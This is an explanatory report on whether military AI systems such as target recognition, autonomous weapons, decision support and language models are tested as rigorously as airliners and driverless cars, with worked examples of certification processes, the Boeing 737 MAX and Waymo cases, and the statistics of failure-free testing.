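# Whether military AI is tested before deployment as thoroughly as other safety-critical technologies

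## What testing before deployment means, and which military AI systems are in question

Testing before deployment means finding out whether a system does its job, and where it fails, before people depend on it. Military artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent subject of such testing. Most of the systems in question use machine learning, in which software learns a task from many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use these systems to spot vehicles in drone video, rank targets, steer weapons and draft documents.

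Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, so the US Department of Defense comes up often. It has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" refers to it under either name. Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

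### One drone, from the workshop to the field

A hypothetical small reconnaissance drone carries a camera and a model (a trained piece of software) that labels each vehicle in view as military or civilian and sends the result to an operator. The contract requires the drone to find nine in ten military trucks from 500 metres in daylight.

In developmental testing, the first stage, the developer or the government office managing the programme looks for faults and checks technical performance. In US Air Force practice, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), this stage covers individual components, the integration of hardware and software, and compliance with the contract. Much of it is verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, such as whether a drone stays in the air or a model finds nine trucks in ten.

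The second of those checks needs pictures the model was not trained on, because a model can do well on its training pictures and still fail on new ones. Suppose testers show it 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military trucks. It labels 120 vehicles as military and is right about 90 of them. Its recall, the share of the real military trucks that it found, is 90 out of 100, so the drone meets its contract. Its precision, the share of its "military" labels that were right, is 90 out of 120, or 75 percent, so one in four of the vehicles it labels as military is civilian. Yet the model has labelled 960 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, and its developer could truthfully advertise 96 percent accuracy.

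Experts can find some faults before an aircraft flies. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a common type of learned model. After the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, a team of experts looked for commands that could create a hazard, including when control passes between software and human. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

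Operational testing follows, with ordinary users under realistic conditions. Soldiers now fly the drone instead of engineers, over ground they did not choose, while someone plays the enemy. The aim is closer to validation, which means checking that a system does the job its users need. A drone can pass verification and fail here, for instance because the contract specified daylight flight and the unit patrols at dusk. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) directs operational testers to evaluate the users as well as the machine, including whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It also directs testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. In the traditional sequence that the National Academies describe, a system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

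An official must then decide whether to release the drone. The official needs to know its operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it has been shown to work, and its reliability, the probability that it works without failure for a stated time or number of uses in stated conditions. Testers measure an engine's reliability by counting the hours between breakdowns. But software does not wear out, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that errors in learned software are unpredictable in timing and size, so testers will have to define new measures.

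The official may receive the evidence in a safety case (the Pentagon calls it an "assurance case"), a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones. For example, the claim that a drone is safe to use for finding trucks over open country by day might rest on claims about its flight controls, its error rates and the operator's ability to catch mistakes, each supported by test results.

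Two other approvals are narrower in scope. An authority to operate is the cybersecurity approval that software needs before it runs on a US government network. A weapons review is a state's legal check that a new weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are party to the protocol to conduct these reviews. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) notes that the United States has long required legal reviews under its own policy. Neither approval establishes how often the drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

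Release happens in stages. The Air Force declares "initial operating capability" once an ordinary unit can use a system effectively, and full capability often comes several years later. Monitoring in use matters even more for learned software because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A drone trained to recognize trucks in a desert summer may be sent to a snow-covered forest, or the enemy may start hanging branches on its vehicles. The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will be used in conditions absent from their training data. So the drone's users keep records of its performance, testers check it again when conditions change, and engineers retrain the model or go back to an earlier version if it gets worse. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems adds that complete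 testing before deployment is often impossible, since many of the most serious failures are very rare.

### Stress tests and demonstrations

None of these stages guarantees that the tests are hard. The drone's maker could fly it at noon over a dry range, with tanks standing well apart on pale sand and nobody trying to fool it. Such a demonstration shows that the drone can work, which is useful to know early in a project, but it is poor evidence of how often the drone will fail.

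Stress testing means testing a system in conditions harsher than or different from those of normal use, to find where it fails. For the drone, that would mean dust, smoke, dusk, jammed navigation signals, trucks under netting, and civilian vehicles that resemble military ones. Callahan, who works for the AI company Scale AI, describes a convoy of identical commercial pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive that model. He argues that testers should show a system thousands of scenes this ambiguous. He also recommends red teams, groups of testers who play the enemy and try to make the system fail.

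The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems warns that testing a system only in ideal conditions risks overestimating its capability. It also acknowledges that adversarial testing is limited because testers have to guess what an enemy will do and may guess wrong.

### Four kinds of military AI

The imagined drone uses target recognition, software that finds and labels objects in pictures or other sensor data. The best-known real case is Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017. According to GAO, it detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to significant or abnormal activity. Such software can miss a target, such as a tank, or raise a false alarm, such as by labeling a bus as military. The harm depends on what people or machines do with the label.

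An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A drone that carried a warhead, picked out a truck and dived on it unaided would qualify, but one that only steered itself towards a truck its pilot had chosen would not. Much of what the press describes as autonomy may be of this simpler sort. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions reports of "basic autonomy" guiding drones in Ukraine. An autonomous weapon fails when it strikes something it should not, carries on after the situation has changed, or does not respond to an order to stop.

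A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. It may use the output of target recognition, but it also proposes what to do. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through a platform called the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Failures in such a system can be hard to see because a recommendation based on outdated information looks as precise as a sound one. The person in charge may approve it out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. (The Pentagon's glossary also uses the term for too little trust.) Testing the software alone therefore shows little about how the system will perform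 in use, so tests have to include the person making the decision, working at the pace of a real operation.

General language models on military networks, the same kind of chatbots that civilians use, are the newest of the four and probably have the most users. In August 2026 the Pentagon approved OpenAI's ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, a platform open to 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*). In September, Graham reported that the platform had had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Kane and Chaudhry write that the number of authorised suppliers of advanced models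 on the department's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on May 1.

A language model typically fails by giving a fluent answer that is false. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those figures date from 2025 and newer models may do better, but the wide range still shows that a good score on one task is little guide to performance on the next. The tasks are also open-ended. A staff officer can ask the same model to summarise a report, translate an intercept or compare plans of attack, so testers have to find out which jobs the model is fit for as well as how well it does each one. In February 2025, the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems described the testing of generative AI, which includes language models, as "still in its infancy".

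These kinds of system overlap in practice. Claude, a general language model, was used for decision support inside the Maven Smart System, and an autonomous weapon usually needs target recognition to find its targets.

### Why learned software is harder to test

In conventional software a person wrote each rule, so a tester who finds a fault can, at least in principle, trace it to a line of code. Faults in a learned model can't be traced this way because its behaviour comes from the examples in its training data, and its developers often cannot tell which features of those examples it relies on. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a hypothetical vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but actually stops for a certain shade of red, and such a vehicle would pass every test with a real stop sign.

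Testers also lack a complete specification to check against. An engineer can write down what a brake must do, but not what a truck looks like from every angle, in every light and under every kind of camouflage, which is why developers train models on examples. The examples then serve as part of the specification, and any gap in them limits what the model can do.

Perhaps the greatest problem for testers of machine learning is that they often can't reason from one test to the next. If an aircraft handles well at 3,000 metres and at 5,000, engineers can usually infer that it will handle well at 4,000, because physics makes its behaviour change smoothly. They also know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, no comparable theory exists for most machine learning. A very small change in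 the input can flip the output, and failures can occur anywhere in the range of conditions rather than mainly at its edges. The drone might recognise a truck from 400 metres and from 600 but miss it from 500. Testers may not even be able to repeat the failure, because they cannot recreate the scene exactly as the camera recorded it.

Weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy tactics combine into billions to trillions of possible situations, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, so testers cannot try them all. The guidebook concludes that average and worst-case performance usually need separate tests. Testers can measure average performance by running trials across a planned grid of conditions. To find the worst case, they have to search, using each result to choose a next trial where failure is likely.

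The system being tested also keeps changing. Developers retrain models on new data, and according to the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, even two training runs on the same data can produce different models. A new version may do worse at something the old one did well, so testers have to repeat earlier tests each time. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a short statement from the department's developmental-testing office, calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past".

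Trials of learned software can cost almost nothing, unlike trials of an airframe. A team can run a model through simulated scenes around the clock, faster than real time, and crash it as often as needed. The value of those runs depends on how closely the simulation resembles the battlefield. The difficulties above do not apply to older AI that follows rules written by people, which the Pentagon treats as ordinary software for testing purposes.

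### Who does the testing

The maker knows the system best and tests it first, but it also wants to sell the system. Even an honest maker can adjust a model until it does well on the tests it knows about, which is why some test data is kept secret. The armed service that will use the system has its own testers, but the service may also have a programme to defend and a deadline to meet.

An independent office has less at stake. In the United States, this is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the "Pentagon test office" from here on), which oversees weapons testing independently of the armed services. It also advises the Secretary of Defense, according to *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the "Pentagon AI office") has a more mixed position because it leads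 AI policy and adoption in the department and also issues guidance on how to test AI. Outside bodies such as GAO can audit the department, and university researchers can run their own experiments, mostly on models that anyone can obtain.

Independent testing is of little use if the testers lack access to the vendor's data and tools. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, government testers sometimes cannot obtain or reproduce key data that vendors hold, and some vendors use their own labels and tools without making clear how they work. A tester without this information can observe the drone's behavior but cannot check whether the test images resemble the ones it was trained on.

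For each kind of military AI, the evidence must show whether the rules require testing, whether anyone carries it out, whether the tests are hard enough to expose the failures that matter, and whether people outside the programme can see the results.

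## How aircraft and road vehicles are tested before release

An airliner cannot carry passengers until its maker has shown a government regulator that the design is safe. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) describes an FAA process of up to eight phases under two sets of federal rules, one for the approval procedure and one for the standards an airliner must meet.

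Of the technologies compared here with military AI, airliners face the strictest testing requirements. Driverless cars are more similar to military AI because both use machine learning to interpret sensor data, but governments require much less of the cars' makers before release than of aircraft makers.

### How often a system may fail

Long before an aircraft's first flight, engineers go through each of its functions, such as braking or displaying airspeed, and ask what would happen if it stopped, started at the wrong moment or gave false information. They grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and the grade determines how often the regulator allows it to happen. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains one way for manufacturers to comply with the main rule on aircraft systems. The last column gives the matching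 software grade.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
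| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of one in a billion from an overall target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 different failures that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each failure is a hundredth of the overall target, or one in a billion per hour (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹).

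No maker can fly enough hours to confirm such a figure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours. Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, which are high enough to measure. Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of its two pumps to work, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is well within the limit.

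That calculation is reliable only if the failures are independent. A fault in a shared power supply can stop both pumps at once, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The FAA therefore does not generally accept a calculation alone as sufficient proof. It also bars designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, and it expects the analysis to allow for likely errors by pilots and maintenance staff.

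### How aviation checks software

Running two copies of the same program does not protect against software errors, because both copies will make the same mistake. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex, interconnected systems may be impossible, because nobody can list every state they could be in, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Aviation therefore controls how people write and check the software, and requires more checks where a failure would do more harm.

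The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which RTCA, an American standards body, published in 2011. It sets no objectives for software at level E, 26 at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. At level A, someone other than the author has to confirm that the team has met 30 of the 71.

Many of the objectives concern traceability: the developer must link each piece of code to a written requirement, and each requirement to a test. The developer must also remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. The standard also sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At level C, they must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program evaluate to both true and false.

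Level A adds a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Testers need three cases: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations but still enough to reveal a condition that the programmer left out or connected wrongly.

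All of this helps to show that software meets its requirements. It is much less effective at finding errors in the requirements themselves, and such errors led to the system's best-known recent failure.

### Tests to destruction and in flight

Regulators also require an aircraft's structure to carry one and a half times its limit load, the greatest load expected in service, for at least three seconds without failing. To show that it can, manufacturers have mounted a complete airframe in a test rig and bent its wings upwards with hydraulic jacks. In February 2006 the wing of the Airbus A380 broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, just short of the requirement, and Airbus strengthened it.

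Testers fire dead birds from a gas gun into an aircraft engine running at take-off power. A single large bird, weighing up to 3.65 kilograms for the biggest engines, is allowed to wreck the engine, but it must not make the engine burn out of control or throw heavy debris through its casing. After taking in several medium-sized birds, an engine must still deliver at least three-quarters of its thrust and keep running for 20 minutes. In another test, engineers release a fan blade at full speed, usually with an explosive charge, and the casing must contain the damage.

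Certification tests cover only the dangers that regulators have thought of. In January 2009, Canada geese heavier than the birds used in the engine's certification tests disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River. The FAA added a new bird test for engines in 2023.

Flight testing starts in the conditions where engineers are most confident. O'Connor, in *The Right Stuff for AI*, describes the sequence from his time as a US Air Force flight test engineer. The aircraft taxis slowly, then fast, and its first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. The team then flies it faster, slower or higher in steps, until it has behaved safely at the limits of its design. The results set the limits for ordinary pilots, who usually stay well inside them. Testing in steps works because a small change in flight conditions usually causes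 only a small change in an aircraft's behaviour, which is often not true of learned software.

Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes the Cooper-Harper scale, on which test pilots rate an aircraft's handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (the pilot will lose control during some part of the task). They choose a rating by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they can perform the task adequately with a tolerable workload. The scale lets two teams compare pilots' opinions. Few tests of decision-support software have an equivalent scale.

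The FAA's pilots fly the new aircraft too, and an aircraft with a new type of jet engine must complete at least 300 hours of flying that resembles normal service. If the evidence is good enough, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate, and a significant change to the design requires further approval. Once the aircraft is in service, makers and airlines must report certain failures, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

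### Military airworthiness

Armed forces mostly approve their own aircraft. In the United States, each service has an airworthiness authority, which checks designs against a common handbook of criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C. Much of the engineering matches civil practice. O'Connor notes that a Pentagon standard on flying qualities, MIL-STD-1797, specifies how an aircraft should respond with a human at the controls, and that the FAA has similar requirements. But the approving authority belongs to the organisation that wants the aircraft, and a senior official can accept a known risk if they judge that the mission justifies it.

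In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to identify this kind of hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The Ministry of Defence set up a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010.

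Airworthiness covers only whether an aircraft can fly without endangering its crew or people below. Weapons trials, which follow separate rules, deal with questions such as whether the software on board picks out the right target.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX got through

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners that had passed the process described above crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

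The cause was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used data from one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

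In its hazard analysis, Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The rule against catastrophic single failures therefore did not apply, so Boeing could have MCAS rely on one sensor. The software then worked as its requirements specified.

Boeing had tested the assumption about pilots in a simulator, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US accident investigator, found in 2019 that the tests made MCAS activate without reproducing the sensor failure that would set it off. A false reading from the sensor also makes the control column shake and triggers warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator therefore dealt with only one of the several problems that the accident crews faced at once.

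FAA was poorly placed to notice the problem. It has too few engineers to check everything itself, so US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by the end of certification. Boeing had also redesigned MCAS late in the programme to work at lower speeds and move the tail about four times as far, but FAA's certification engineers never received a revised safety assessment. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA about the change.

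The FAA did not use its power to ground the MAX after the first crash. It estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The United States grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and after China and Europe had done so.

The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. MCAS, its flight-control software, now compares both sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilot. Pilots must also train for its failure in a simulator. A December 2020 law gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The 2024 guidance on hazard analysis, which implements part of that law, calls for manufacturers to document failure modes and the time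 pilots will need to respond to them.

The FAA still delegates some certification to Boeing. In July 2026, after reviewing Boeing's production and quality systems for eight months, it again let the company certify its own newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). In October it cleared a navigation software problem in the largest version of the MAX, the MAX 10, because pilots remain in control when the problem occurs (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). The FAA may well be right, but its decision again relies on a judgement about what pilots will do. Any claim that a human will catch a military system's errors relies on a similar judgement, and needs testing with the distractions that would accompany a real failure.

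### Who approves a car

Since 1966, federal law in the United States has required carmakers to certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags and include crash tests. No regulator approves a new model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys some cars and tests them, and it can order a recall if it finds a violation or a safety defect. This system gets new cars to buyers quickly, and makers have good reason to be careful because recalls and lawsuits are expensive. But the public is already driving a car when NHTSA first examines it. The standards also contain no driving test for the software of a driverless car.

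European countries use type approval. The maker submits vehicles and documents to a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and an approved laboratory carries out or witnesses the tests. The maker can begin sales once the authority approves the vehicle. This system also has weaknesses. Makers pay the laboratories and can choose which country's authority to apply to, and Volkswagen was able to sell millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and behaved differently during it. EU countries must now also check cars already on the market.

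For fully driverless vehicles, a 2022 EU regulation adds an audit of the maker's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports on incidents in service. It also gives an indicative threshold of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though makers can argue for another figure. US federal rules have no equivalent threshold.

Carmakers in the United States voluntarily follow three industry standards that fill part of the gap. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics malfunction, such as a steering motor that fails on a motorway. Engineers score each hazard on how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver could keep control. They combine the scores into a grade from A to D, with D the most demanding. At grade D, the target for random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours, about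 ten times the rate aviation allows for catastrophic failures. Many hazards move towards grade D in a driverless car because there is no driver to keep control.

A car can also cause a crash when nothing has malfunctioned. Its camera may work perfectly and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. It sorts driving situations by whether they are safe or hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers are supposed to redesign the car to cope with the known hazards and to search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road. ISO 21448 is much more relevant than ISO 26262 to military target recognition, where most errors occur when the equipment is working.

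UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles. It lists topics that a safety case must address, from unusual pedestrians to faulty maintenance, and calls for an independent assessment and for measurements in service that would show if the safety case was wrong. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test, so a company can follow it and still set its own level of acceptable risk.

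### Driverless cars: permits and results

In the United States, companies get permission to run driverless cars mostly from the states. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each of three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. The company has to show what it has tested and say where and in what conditions its cars will drive, but the DMV relies largely on the company's own tests. Arizona asks for little more than written statements from the company.

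Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, also tests its cars in stages. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions trials on closed courses before phased testing on public roads. In a new city, Waymo first drives with a specialist on board, then carries only employees in cars with nobody at the wheel, and finally opens the service to the public. Test pilots gradually expand an aircraft's flight envelope in a similar way, but Waymo itself decides when most of its steps are complete.

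Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82 percent lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 percent less frequent. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent less frequent.

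Waymo gets these figures by comparing the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, with police records of human crashes in the same cities. It adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report an estimated 32 percent of them. It does not correct the serious-injury rate for underreporting, so that comparison probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

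Waymo still assesses its own safety, though others can download the data it uses. Quartz (2026) also cautions that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and that the number of severe crashes is small. The published figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The difference is large, but comparing deaths alone would require far more miles of driving.

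The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion after examining about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers reviewed the federal crash reports individually and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

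The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Companies that operate self-driving cars have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo is the only one that volunteers its mileage.

A low average can hide a serious weakness in particular situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company had already installed a software fix by mid-November, but most of the violations under review came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

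On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and similar incidents had continued despite earlier corrections. Another car was filmed trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the second time that year Waymo had halted freeway rides in California. Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

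Waymo's excellent safety record on surface streets could not have predicted its cars' problems in freeway construction zones. The record compares the cars with human drivers only on surface streets, and the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as crashes even if freeways had been included. A good record in one set of conditions can therefore miss a problem just outside them, and military systems are likely to meet unfamiliar conditions much more often than a taxi does.

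### Machine learning in civil aircraft

Aviation regulators have been far slower than road-vehicle regulators to let learned software make safety-critical decisions. One reason is that the methods in DO-178C don't suit such software. No engineer can link each of the millions of numbers in a neural network to a written requirement. Coverage tests are also nearly useless, because a typical network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decision points. A handful of test images might exercise all of the code while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

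EASA has gone furthest in working out what to require instead. It sorts aviation AI into four levels by how much the system leaves to people (EASA, 2026). Level 0 software only gathers and analyses information. Level 1 software assists a person, and level 2 software takes decisions or actions under human oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention.

EASA expects different evidence for machine-learning systems than for ordinary software. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data represent them. They also have to test how well the model handles unseen data and small disturbances in its input, and they need a plan for detecting any decline in performance in service. EASA also asks whether the human's role is realistic, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

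Most of this is still guidance or proposal. EASA published its first proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026 it published a draft, the first to cover level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and took comments on it until August (EASA, 2026). The timetable has been slipping. In October 2024 the head of EASA's AI programme said the framework would allow certification of a level 1 system in 2025, according to *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024). EASA's account of its progress in September 2026 lists guidance, proposals and research but no certified system.

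The FAA published an AI roadmap in August 2024 rather than detailed requirements. As FAA (2024) outlined to its research advisers, the roadmap separates "learned" AI, which the developer freezes before release, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. A frozen model stays the same as the version testers examined. How to certify a model that changes in flight is much less clear, because any certificate would describe a version that no longer exists.

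Both regulators are waiting for a machine learning equivalent of DO-178C, the technical standard for conventional code. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026, and a supporting study on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

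As of December 2026, regulators have no established way to approve a model that keeps learning in service or one that flies an airliner without a pilot in charge. Narrow uses will probably be approved first. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* predicts that makers will begin with applications that engineers can verify thoroughly. Designers can also pair a learned model with simpler, conventional software that monitors the model's output and overrides it when it goes outside safe limits. This lets them certify the conventional software to the highest level.

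This caution delays new technology. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine, the time authorities take to certify unfamiliar technology has historically been the most prominent and contentious obstacle to introducing it. An airline passenger loses little if an AI co-pilot arrives five years late, because existing aircraft are already very safe. The same delay could lead to more deaths on the roads, where human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States alone. Armed forces similarly argue that soldiers need better equipment now.

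### What the stronger systems have in common

Airliner certification and, to a lesser extent, European car approval share five features that can be used to judge how military AI is tested. These features do not cover how a system performs when an intelligent opponent is trying to make it fail, because civil regulators seldom need to consider this outside cybersecurity.

| | Airliners | Cars in Europe | Cars in the United States |
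|---|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | Probability limits for each grade of failure | Equipment standards, plus an indicative death rate for driverless vehicles | Equipment standards, but none for driving software |
| Independent approval | Regulator certifies the design, but delegates much of the checking | National authority approves before sale | None at federal level; some states issue driverless permits |
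| Testing to failure | Wings, engines and other parts | Crash tests | Crash tests, mostly by the maker |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for makers and airlines | Mandatory for driverless vehicles | Mandatory for driverless crashes, but without mileage |
| Power to ground | Regulator can ground a fleet | Authorities can withdraw approval | Federal recalls; states can suspend driverless permits |

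US car rules are weakest before a car is sold. They require no independent approval and set no threshold for how well driving software must perform, so in some states a company can put a driverless car on the road mainly on its own judgement. The reporting rules are better but incomplete, because crash counts without miles driven cannot show which company's cars are dangerous. The power to stop a dangerous vehicle is divided. In November 2026, California could take Waymo's cars off the state's freeways, but in Arizona, Texas and Florida, Waymo itself chose to take its cars off freeways.

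## How many tests it takes to show that failures are rare

Rarer failures take more tests to rule out. Once officials have decided how often a military system may fail, they can use simple probability to calculate the smallest number of trials that could support the claim that it stays within that limit.

### The failure-free test

Suppose an autonomous weapon has a probability p of picking the wrong object in each test. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A weapon that errs in 1 percent of tests has a 90 percent chance of passing 10 in a row and just under a 5 percent chance of passing 299. Ten straight passes are therefore weak evidence that a weapon's error rate is below 1 percent.

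To plan a test, officials choose the highest failure probability they will accept, p, and the confidence they want, C. Testers then need enough trials that a weapon failing with probability p would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the formula, with n rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Highest acceptable failure probability | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
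|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below a limit p takes about 3 divided by p trials without a failure, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many trials. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure.

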